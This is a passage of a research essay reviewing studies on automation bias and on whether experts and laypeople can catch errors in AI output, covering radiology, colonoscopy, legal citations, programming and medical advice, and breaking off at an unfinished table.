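In all four experiments, wrong advice did the least damage in the most experienced group. The evidence is weakest for the X-rays, where the difference in accuracy between students and radiographers was not statistically significant. However, Rainey and colleagues found that students reported changing their minds significantly more often after seeing the AI's verdict, in 32.7% of cases compared with 19.3% for radiographers. The radiographers still used the AI's advice, since correct feedback raised their accuracy by 14.7 percentage points, slightly more than it raised the students'.

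The results differ on whether enough experience removes the problem. The neuroradiologists and the advanced residents showed no measurable harm from wrong advice, while the very experienced mammogram readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Seniority can't be the whole explanation, because the advanced residents were still in training. The tasks probably matter as well. A false aneurysm mark points to a particular spot, where a specialist can see a normal loop in the vessel. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, suggests that AI helps clinicians most when they can check its output this easily. A BI-RADS category rates a whole examination, with no single spot to inspect. In the written cases, the findings were already in words, and the wrong risk estimates differed from the sound ones by at least 33 percentage points, so an attentive reader had a good chance of noticing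 the conflict. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

Small samples also weaken the finding of "no measurable harm." The neuroradiologists' figures come from three people and 30 ratings. Among the advanced residents, correct decisions fell by an estimated 1.3 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from an 8.5-point improvement to an 11.2-point fall. The data are therefore compatible with wrong advice causing about one extra mistake in every nine cases.

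All four experiments also included wrong advice in 30% to 50% of cases, far more than a hospital would accept from a working system, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Sánchez concludes that Dratsch and colleagues showed that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice, but not how large the effect is in routine screening. It could be larger, because frequent errors may put readers on their guard, while a radiologist who has seen 200 correct suggestions in a row may have stopped looking for errors. It could also be smaller, because a doctor with a real patient may take more care than a volunteer, and some volunteers in the X-ray study viewed the images on their phones.

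The aneurysm scans tested readers only on false marks, which at least show them where to look. A missed aneurysm leaves no mark to check, yet many of the readers told Kim and colleagues that they weren't very worried about misses. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study that suggests they should be. It tested ten professional mammogram readers from the breast-screening program of Britain's National Health Service. Of the cancers that the AI had failed to flag, the readers found a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI's prompts. The study was small and deliberately included many errors, but it fits the earlier point that confirming a flaw is easier than ruling flaws out.

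The least experienced readers also had the most to gain. The residents in the aneurysm study found 69% of the aneurysms on their own and all of them with the software. They also raised more false alarms with it, though the increase was not statistically significant. Applied strictly, the recognition rule would keep the software from these residents because they can't reliably tell a false mark from a true one. That would be a mistake in a hospital where a specialist reviews suspicious scans, since the specialist can dismiss a false mark but may never see a scan that a resident has passed as normal.

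### A first look and a close reading

Reading a scan involves both recognition on sight and deliberate search, and these experiments don't separate the two. An exam in Polish law separates them more clearly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three language models for the qualifying exam of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the practical part, each model had to write a judgment on an unseen case within the time limit for human candidates. The exam's official jury marked the results.

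The jury saw that the judgments were legally flawed only after reading them closely. They looked formally correct and well written, and at first seemed legally valid. Candidates needed at least 50 points out of 100 to pass. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 37, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 30, and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, 8. All three models received zero for their use of legal provisions, although GPT-4.1 and Claude each earned 7 of the 10 points for language. The judges remarked that GPT-4.1's text, which looked the most like a real ruling, "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". It cited irrelevant case law and addressed a legal problem that the case did not contain.

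The jurors had the same legal knowledge when they were impressed as when they gave the zeros, but they read more closely the second time. A lawyer who skims an AI's draft before a deadline has the expertise the recognition rule requires, but may use no more of it than the jury did at first. The share of errors an expert catches in practice therefore depends on how much time they spend, and a user who says "I would recognize a correct answer" may be thinking of what they would notice if they read carefully.

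Karp and colleagues also had another model, GPT-4o, mark the judgments, and gave it the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. It awarded 88, 90 and 85 points, including 28 out of 30 for legal provisions for each judgment. Its written feedback dealt mostly with surface features, and it did not detect that the judgments differed from the correct analysis.

Karp and colleagues report the jury's first impression only as an informal observation, and don't say how many jurors shared it or how long it lasted. The three models date from 2025, and current models would probably make fewer legal mistakes. But current models write at least as fluently, so readers are unlikely to be any better at spotting the remaining mistakes at first glance.

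### Experienced programmers and AI code

Programmers can run AI-written code, but they still do much of their reviewing by reading. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested how well programmers judge AI-written assertions, which are short lines of code that raise an error if a function's result breaks a stated condition. Each of 86 Python programmers with a range of professional backgrounds judged ten assertions, a balanced mix of correct and incorrect ones.

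One of the functions returned the items that two lists had in common, without repeats. Its incorrect assertion did not remove repeats from the first list. If the first list was 1, 1, 2 and the second was 1, 4, the function correctly returned a single 1, but the assertion would pass only if it returned two. The mistake is easy to see once someone points it out, but the line looks plausible and works for most inputs.

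Overall, programmers rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions and 26% of the correct ones, so they did better than chance. When they accepted an assertion, the odds that it was wrong fell by about 30%, similar to the reduction the very experienced radiologists achieved. The programmers were about equally confident about correct and incorrect assertions, at roughly 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, so they could not have used their own doubts to decide which ones needed a second look. In a follow-up study, ten developers thought aloud and often compared the assertion with the function's documentation clause by clause. Kaufman and Murali think this helps explain why the developers missed some mistakes.

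For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched them do security-related coding tasks with an AI assistant. They compared engineers who had learned their trade before AI tools were widely available, those who had adopted the tools mid-career, and those who had used them throughout their working lives. An engineer's group did not reliably predict how well they handled security. None of those who did the coding tasks mentioned security in their first request to the AI, even when they had just explained the relevant dangers in the interview.

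Bappy and colleagues suggest that programmers used to think about security while writing code. When the AI writes it, they have to do that thinking during review, under time pressure, and they do it less consistently. If this is right, some of an expert's knowledge comes to mind mainly while doing the task, so experts who delegate the task are less likely to use it. But the study had only 15 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate advantage for the more experienced engineers.

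Years in the profession are also a crude measure of whether someone knows about security. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) examines security experience directly, in a study of developers working with Google's Gemini. Some participants with that experience believed it helped them find weak points in the generated code. One without it trusted the code because they were "not knowledgeable enough about security implementations" to tell whether it was insecure. Under the recognition rule, this participant should not delegate. But among developers with no security experience, those who used Gemini scored slightly higher for security than those who worked without AI.

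Less experienced programmers seem to know that AI code can be misleading. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed people about "vibe coding", in which a user describes a program and lets the AI write it. Respondents at different levels of experience had broadly similar views of the results, including that the code may look correct but have deeper problems. Knowing this helps them decide whether to have the code reviewed, but it doesn't show the reviewer which line is wrong.

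### Whether the skill lasts

Checkers also need to keep their expertise while using AI. If doctors get worse at finding disease unaided, they will probably also find less of what the AI misses. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

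Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The 19 doctors involved had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study covered 1,443 examinations they carried out without AI. In the three months before the system arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations. In the three months afterwards, when they were using AI for some other patients, the share was 22.4%. The Hospitalist quotes the researchers as saying they were surprised, because they had expected experienced clinicians to be less affected.

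Because the study compared detection rates before and after, anything else that changed at the centres between the two periods could have lowered the rate. Zhou's main concern is that the patients differed. One known difference should have raised the rate, because the share of women fell from 62% to 55% and men are more likely to have adenomas. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for the differences they had recorded, but they could not adjust for unrecorded ones. They also did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, though not significantly, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

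The decline was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. This might mean the more skilled doctors had more skill to lose. The same pattern would also appear if those centres had an unusually good three months and then returned to normal.

A larger study has since found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

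| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they had the AI was statistically significant. Neither group differed significantly between the first phase and the last, so the doctors had apparently neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting from the AI. Of the six experienced doctors, three found less at the end than at the beginning and three found more. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which makes that group's final figure less certain. The doctors also estimated polyp size by eye.

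Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things. The Norwegian doctors no longer had any AI in the final phase, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other patients. Doctors' attention might drop while they use AI every day and recover once it is gone. If so, both results could be correct, and the Polish one would matter more for the recognition rule, because a hospital that finds AI useful will keep using it and need doctors who can catch its mistakes.

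Okumura and colleagues provide some evidence for that situation too. Over three years in which the system was in use, they found no decline in detection rates in examinations done without AI. Doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster than before. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve over three years of ordinary practice with or without AI, and that improvement could have hidden a loss of skill.

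## Why do people accept errors they have the knowledge to catch?

A doctor who has kept all of their skill still has to apply it to each case. Users who truthfully say they could recognize a correct answer may still accept many wrong ones. To measure the gap between the errors people could catch and the errors they do catch, researchers need to know what those people would have decided without the AI.

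Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate beside each image. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but experts who had been right on their own sometimes switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate. This happened at a rate of about 7%, within the 6% to 11% that earlier studies found in other medical specialties. These experts had answered correctly two weeks earlier, so they presumably knew enough to do so again, although some answers might have changed on a second look even without the AI.

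Other experiments also found that people judged less accurately after seeing incorrect AI suggestions. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people judged legal cases from testimony. Their verdicts fitted the testimony better when they decided before seeing an incorrect AI assessment than when they decided afterwards. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online made decisions about tutoring. When the AI suggested a wrong label, 66% of the tutors' answers and 76% of the online group's were also wrong. People who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions.

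AI advice also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. In the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants almost stopped withholding judgment once they had AI advice, even though the advice was usually wrong. Paying them for accuracy partly reversed this, which suggests they could still judge for themselves when they had a reason to. This is a problem for the recognition rule, because users can follow it only if they notice when they wouldn't recognize a correct answer.

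### How the errors happen

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of using one's own search and judgment. Researchers first studied it in aviation, and they distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the user follows wrong advice, as when a doctor approves a dose that software set ten times too high. In an error of omission, the user misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as happened with the mammogram readers who found fewer unflagged cancers with AI prompts than without them. A lawyer using AI to review a contract can make both kinds, by repeating the AI's misreading of one clause and not reading another that it didn't flag.

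Workload is one suspected cause, because checking competes with everything else the user has to do. Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for half of the images. Under time pressure, the experts did not abandon correct answers more often, but they relied more on the AI, and when it misled them, their final answers were less accurate. Time pressure increased reliance on automation in some earlier experiments and reduced it in others. Automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, possibly because the output itself is laborious to verify.

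Users who have come to trust an AI because its earlier answers were correct have a reason to check less, and often a good one. Suppose an AI is wrong 2% of the time, each check takes five minutes, and the checker catches 44% of errors. The checker will then catch about one error per 114 answers, or one every nine and a half hours. Few people will stay alert through that, and an employer may not want to pay for it.

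It is less clear whether a run of correct answers in itself makes people careless. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review of AI in diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, describes an experiment that varied the order in which physicians saw correct and incorrect suggestions. The order did not affect how readily they accepted later ones. According to research summarised in *Is That Clear?* (2026), reliance can also change without any change in the trust people report. Confidence is not much of a safeguard either. In the pathology experiment, experts who were confident when working alone relied less on the AI, but those who felt confident while using it relied on it more.

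The third cause is seeing the AI's answer first. People tend to give too much weight to the first piece of information they receive, which psychologists call anchoring. In the pathology experiment, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did. Giving it that much weight can be reasonable, since the average of two independent estimates is often better than either. But experts who see the AI's number before forming their own have no independent estimate to average with it.

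### A trial with trained doctors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether AI training keeps doctors from accepting a chatbot's errors. Between June and August 2025 they recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations along with their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Three other physicians scored the reasoning without knowing who had received the errors.

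The group given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and the group given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The preferred diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the group given errors.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the misled group averaged about 62% on the other three, about 23 points below the other group. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the drop among those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

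The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice raising the first group's score. A physician who would have missed a diagnosis alone might get it right in that group because ChatGPT named it, but miss it in the other group with or without the planted error. The trial shows that the quality of the advice matters a great deal, but not how many mistakes the physicians would have avoided on their own. It also can't show that the training was useless, since everyone had received it.

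Wrong information from any source can harm reasoning, so the result does not necessarily mean that the physicians were biased toward machines either. A misleading referral letter might have done as much harm. To test for such a bias, a trial would have to give the same wrong advice to two groups of physicians, attributing it to an AI for one group and to a colleague for the other. If both groups followed it equally often, the problem would be advice in general. A third group with no advice would show how well the physicians could do alone.

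In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-ray cases with diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some participants were told it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice made diagnoses significantly less accurate under either label. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but this didn't affect the accuracy of their diagnoses. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians misdiagnosed both cases in which the advice was wrong.

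These results suggest that the problem is wrong advice from any source, but they don't settle the question. A follow-up with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used only correct advice and found that physicians were more accurate when the advice was labeled as coming from AI. A preference for AI advice would produce that result, and it would do harm when the AI was wrong. The first experiment also predates ChatGPT, and doctors' attitudes to AI may have changed since.

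For someone following the recognition rule, a missed error does the same damage whichever bias caused it, but the cause matters for choosing a remedy. If people miss errors because they have received advice, whether from a machine or a person, warning them that machines make mistakes will do little. A second opinion from a colleague who has read the AI's answer may also fail, because the colleague has received the same advice.

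### Noticing an error without acting on it

Lack of knowledge can't explain many of the errors that experts missed when rating teaching videos in the EduPanel study. Dong and colleagues recruited 12 people with teaching experience, who scored 12 videos on ten qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first scored each video without help. Then they saw the AI's score and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own score. The instructions warned them that the AI could be wrong, but didn't mention that the researchers had planted errors. The researchers kept only planted errors that a rater could verify from the video itself.

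The experts still caught only 44% of the planted errors, and they wrongly flagged 10% of the correct scores. The catch rate rose with the size of the error, from 29% for scores that were two points off on the five-point scale to 41% for three points and only 55% for four, where the AI had given one point to something that deserved five, or the reverse.

Experts were counted as catching an error only if they rated their agreement 1 or 2 out of 5. Someone who chose the neutral 3 may have had doubts but was counted as missing the error. Teaching quality is also partly a matter of taste, and the experts' unaided scores agreed only moderately. The 44% may therefore understate how often they sensed that something was wrong.

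The experts revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognize a problem without changing their rating. But these experts had already scored the videos on their own, so leaving a sound rating alone was the right response to a planted error. Although they failed to flag 56% of the planted errors, they left at least 79% of their ratings beside those errors unchanged. An expert who had only approved or rejected the AI's scores would have let all of the unflagged errors through. However, the experts also left most of their ratings alone when the AI was right and could have corrected them.

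### Invented citations in court

Lawyers who file invented citations could usually have caught them by looking them up. Steven Schwartz's 2023 brief was an early example. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of legal decisions about AI-fabricated material, which had 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

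Most of these cases involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Those people may not know where to look up a case, but lawyers do. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California attorney from an insurance case after finding inaccurate and fictitious citations in three of his filings. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, November 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited a case that didn't exist. Two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI response generated during an internet search. If so, she may never have decided to delegate anything to AI, so a rule about when to delegate would not have come to mind.

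Lawyers in a Delaware case failed to check their brief properly even after an explicit warning. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a dispute over legal fees in which the defendants complained to the court about made-up quotations and false statements of law in the plaintiffs' brief. The plaintiffs' lawyers admitted the next day that they had revised the brief with AI without verifying its citations, and they filed a correction. It removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases in place. The lawyers knew exactly which passages to check, but they apparently corrected only what was easiest to see.

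Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, can't show how often lawyers miss AI errors. It mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed and those that lawyers caught before filing. There is also no count of filings written with AI, though the number must be large. Hicks cites a survey from the summer of 2026 in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms between terms, said they used AI at work. Charlotin thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered.

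Charlotin's count has also been falling, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. The last figure covers little more than half a quarter, and some recent decisions may not have reached him yet. Robert reports that Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. If he is right, fewer invented cases reach the courts because the AI invents fewer, and lawyers may be no better at checking than before. The remaining errors may also be harder to find. A database search can show that a case doesn't exist, but the Delaware brief misdescribed real decisions, and someone had to read those decisions to find the errors.

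### Judging first

If seeing the AI's answer first causes part of the problem, people could commit to their own answer before looking. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 160 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. Each trainee worked through 12 classroom scenarios, choosing a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI recommendations were sound and half contained a plausible mistake. One misleading recommendation treated a quiet student as disengaged, although the student took notes and finished the work.

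When the recommendation was misleading, trainees who had recorded their own answer first had 1.9 times the odds of a correct final answer, and their odds of copying the misleading plan and reason in full were 60% lower. When the recommendation was sound, their odds of a correct answer were an estimated 18% lower. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but the confidence interval runs from 40% lower to 13% higher, so answering first may well make trainees less accurate when the recommendation is sound.

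A larger study of skin diagnosis gives a less clear result. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes it as showing that doctors' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first. The study appeared in Nature Medicine in August 2026, and an earlier version is Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. It tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. Some made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion and others did so afterwards. Everyone then had a second chance to decide.

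Whether the AI went first made no significant difference to final accuracy for the public or the physicians. But among physicians who saw a language model's explanation, the share who were "deferential", meaning right only when the AI was right, was 19 percentage points higher when the AI went first. The study split the physicians across eight conditions, with about 19 in each, so the difference amounts to three or four people. Each physician also saw only two or three wrong suggestions on average, which is little evidence for calling anyone deferential.

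Columbia DBMI also reports that physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, but their first diagnosis without AI was correct only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Medical students given the same task deferred to the AI more often, which is better evidence that experience helps.

Seeing the AI's answer first can even be an advantage when the AI is good. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US clinicians diagnose written cases with a customised GPT-4. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when they went first, and 75% with conventional resources alone. The three-point difference between the two orders was not significant, but clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps. The trial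 had no planted errors, and the AI working alone did at least as well as the clinicians who used it.

Whether to judge first therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose judging first saves *a* points of accuracy when the AI is wrong and costs *b* points when it is right. With an error rate of *e*, it improves accuracy on average only if

$$\frac{a}{b} > \frac{1-e}{e}$$

In Yan's experiment the AI was wrong half the time, so judging first was worthwhile if the benefit when the AI was wrong exceeded the loss when it was right. For an AI that is wrong 20% of the time, the benefit has to be more than four times the loss, and for one that is wrong 2% of the time, more than 49 times. A user may still prefer to judge first if the AI's rare errors are much more harmful than their own.

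Everett and colleagues also found that the AI could anchor on the clinician's diagnoses. In a sample of cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Users who want an independent second opinion can write down their own answer without showing it to the AI.

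Judging first is also impractical for long tasks, because the user has to do the task themselves. That may take a radiologist a minute, but a lawyer who drafts a forty-page brief before asking AI for one saves no time. A quicker version, which none of these trials tested, would be to write down a few things that any correct answer must contain before reading the AI's.

### Other remedies

*Is That Clear?* summarises earlier evidence that prompting people to deliberate reduces overreliance, although users rate such systems less favourably, so a company that wants people to enjoy its product may hesitate to add the prompts. Making verification more worthwhile also helps, and courts have tried to do this with penalties. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and wrote that ignorance of AI's risks "is no longer an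 excuse". Some courts also explicitly require checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a state court rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. These measures may have contributed to the fall in Charlotin's numbers, but nobody has separated their effect from that of better models.

Warnings can also direct attention to the answers most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The ratings averaged the judgments of three language models from different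 families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (confidence interval: 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested the benchmark figure and the lights together, so it can't show which of them helped. The lights seem more likely, because they showed physicians which cases to examine. But they may work less well outside the experiment. The researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's recommendations, so the other models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. When an AI makes a mistake of its own on a hard case, other models may make the same mistake and give the wrong answer a green light.

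## How do people without domain knowledge judge answers, and do they know their limits?

The physicians in those trials knew enough medicine to catch a wrong diagnosis, whether or not they did. Many people use AI for work they have never learned to do. Under the recognition rule, they should not delegate such work, but the rule protects them only if they can tell that they lack the knowledge.

### Searching for mistakes without the background

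Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten people in marketing, sales or business development to find mistakes in AI-written analyses of a television company's sales. None had professional experience of programming or data science. For each of eight tasks, the AI wrote and ran some code, then explained its method and results in plain English. Participants saw only the explanation. The setup encouraged them to be suspicious. A note on each task warned that the AI often made mistakes, participants had to restate its method in their own words, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 fee.

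The ten participants caught no flaw consistently, and all of them overlooked some that could have led to a bad business decision. In one task, the AI had to estimate how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. It tried only $1,000, and five of the ten noticed. Another analysis of sudden peaks in sales left out holidays. Most participants missed this, although it concerned their own field more than data science.

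A third analysis gave a sales forecast's mean squared error as about 134 million. Taking the square root shows that a typical forecast was off by roughly 11,600. Whether that is good depends on how much the company sells, which the explanation didn't include. One marketing associate saw no obvious deficiencies in the method. A chief marketing officer objected that "we're just supposed to trust the results", a sound criticism even though the officer may never have heard of mean squared error.

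Participants could therefore judge answers to some extent without technical knowledge, and 72% of the flaws they reported involved technical content. They were better at noticing faulty logic than missing steps, as one would expect if confirming a flaw is easier than ruling flaws out. In a second survey, of 18 people, Virk and Liu split the explanations into clearly separated steps. With this layout, eight of nine readers noticed that the AI had tried only one price. When the layout also listed alternatives to each step, only four of nine noticed, although the alternatives seemed to help on some other tasks.

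These are very small groups, and some of the flaws are debatable. None of the ten people in the first survey objected when the AI looked for the best marketing plan only within the range of spending the company had already tried. But the task had asked for "reasonable ranges", so a careful marketer might have approved. Every analysis contained at least one flaw, so the study couldn't measure how often people find fault with a flawless one. Some criticisms were certainly wrong. For example, one participant thought the analysis should have used more data for testing the forecast than for building it.

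ChatGPT made beginners slightly worse at a related task, according to Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*. They gave 34 computer engineering students lists of about 40 requirements (statements of what software has to do) for simple video games. The students looked for weaknesses such as vague terms ("user-friendly") or two requirements with contradictory numbers. Each student inspected one list alone and another with ChatGPT, a week apart.

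The students were scored on both how many of the real weaknesses they found and how many of their reports were right. Their average score was about 8% lower with ChatGPT. The uncertainty ranges of the two averages overlapped, so the true loss may be smaller or even zero, but ChatGPT did not make the students more accurate or save them significant time. Those who started without ChatGPT improved by about 12% between the two sessions, compared with about 7% for those who started with it. Beginners who rely on AI from the start may be slower to learn the skill they need to check it.

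### Legal and medical advice

Most people who ask a chatbot about a parking ticket or a cough want to know what to do and aren't looking for errors in the answer. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) measured how willing members of the UK public were to act on legal advice. ChatGPT and a lawyer each answered the same 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. Participants saw one of the two answers and rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on it.

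Laypeople who didn't know who had written the advice were more willing to act on ChatGPT's answers than on the lawyers', with average ratings of 7.23 and 6.74. A second experiment with 78 new people found a smaller gap in the same direction, 7.08 to 6.82. When participants knew the source, there was no significant difference. In a third experiment, 110 people guessed which answers came from an AI and did better than chance, so laypeople could detect some difference in the writing.

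The experiments measured whether people were willing to act on the advice, not whether it was right, so they don't show that people preferred bad advice. The typical participant in the first experiment also got through 20 cases in under 15 minutes, or about 45 seconds each, and someone facing eviction would presumably read more slowly.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on a health website, had a language model answer them, and asked four physicians to rate the accuracy of its answers. Based on these ratings, 56% of the answers were high-accuracy and 44% were low-accuracy. Across three experiments, 300 members of the public rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' own. They also tended to say they would follow the advice, even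 when it was potentially harmful.

One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the usual treatment is a drainage tube. The AI said the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A reader who knows nothing about lungs could easily take the AI's answer for the more careful one.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the doctors, who had written quick replies for a website. One of their published examples has several spelling mistakes. The low-accuracy group also includes answers that physicians were merely unsure about. Still, participants gave high ratings to answers that physicians doubted.

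People trust chatbots more for some tasks than for others. *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test* (2023) reports that laypeople trusted them to answer lower-risk health questions. Using chatbots only for such questions is a sensible way to limit harm from wrong answers, provided people can tell which questions are low-risk. A parent, for example, may wrongly think a baby's cough is trivial.

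### What people go by instead

Readers who can't judge the content of an answer can still judge it by its form. Well-organized, fluent writing used to be some evidence of competence, because people who didn't understand a subject usually wrote about it badly. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, points out that AI breaks this connection, since a novice can now produce text that looks like an expert's.

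A cue of this kind helps only if it is more common in correct answers than in wrong ones. Suppose an AI writes 5% of its correct answers and 5% of its wrong answers clumsily, and a reader rejects every answer that seems clumsy. The reader rejects the same share of correct and wrong answers, so the answers they accept are wrong exactly as often as the full set.

Shekar and colleagues asked participants to rate how well they understood each medical answer on a scale from 1 to 5. The AI's high-accuracy answers averaged 4.53, its low-accuracy answers 4.56, and the doctors' answers 4.32. Participants rated the AI's answers as easier to understand than the doctors', regardless of how accurate the AI's answers were.

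People also use length as a cue. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from older language models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They varied the length of the explanations. For one model, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Length can't fully explain why people like AI answers, however, because the doctors' and the AI's answers in Shekar and colleagues' study were about equally long.

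Readers also respond to how sure the AI sounds. When an explanation began with "I am not sure", people thought the answer was much less likely to be correct than when it began with "I am sure". This is reasonable if the model expresses doubt mainly when it is likely to be wrong. But default explanations didn't convey the models' own uncertainty well, and a user can't tell from a confident sentence whether the confidence has any basis. Koch describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which the AI's expressed confidence also affected how confident people felt about their own judgments, and continued to do so after the AI was gone.

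Citations look like better evidence than style because a reader can check them. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues had people evaluate answers from several language models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser and checking took more work, evaluators relied more on fluency, structure and plausible-looking citations, and let wrong but well-formed answers pass. They also confused qualities they had to judge separately, such as relevance and correctness. The study didn't isolate the effect of citations, so we can't tell from it how many errors a reference list helps to hide. But false citations can mislead even people who know how to check them, as happened with the lawyers who filed invented cases.

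### Whether people know that they can't judge

Under the recognition rule, users have to judge their own ability before they judge any answer. The judicial guidance in England and Wales leaves this assessment to judges, who at least know which areas of law they have practised. Laypeople are less equipped to make it, because they need some knowledge of tax to know how a tax return can go wrong.

Most people know that AI makes mistakes. In the survey reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 70% of respondents said it makes them at least sometimes, and a majority said it at least sometimes invents things that don't exist. But knowing this doesn't enable people to tell which answers are wrong.

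Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people can tell correct answers from wrong ones. They calculated how often a person was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect judgment 100%. The same measure works for a model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer, which users don't normally see. The table adds two other studies in which people judged their own answers.

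| Whose confidence, and in what | How often it was higher for the correct answer |
|---|---|
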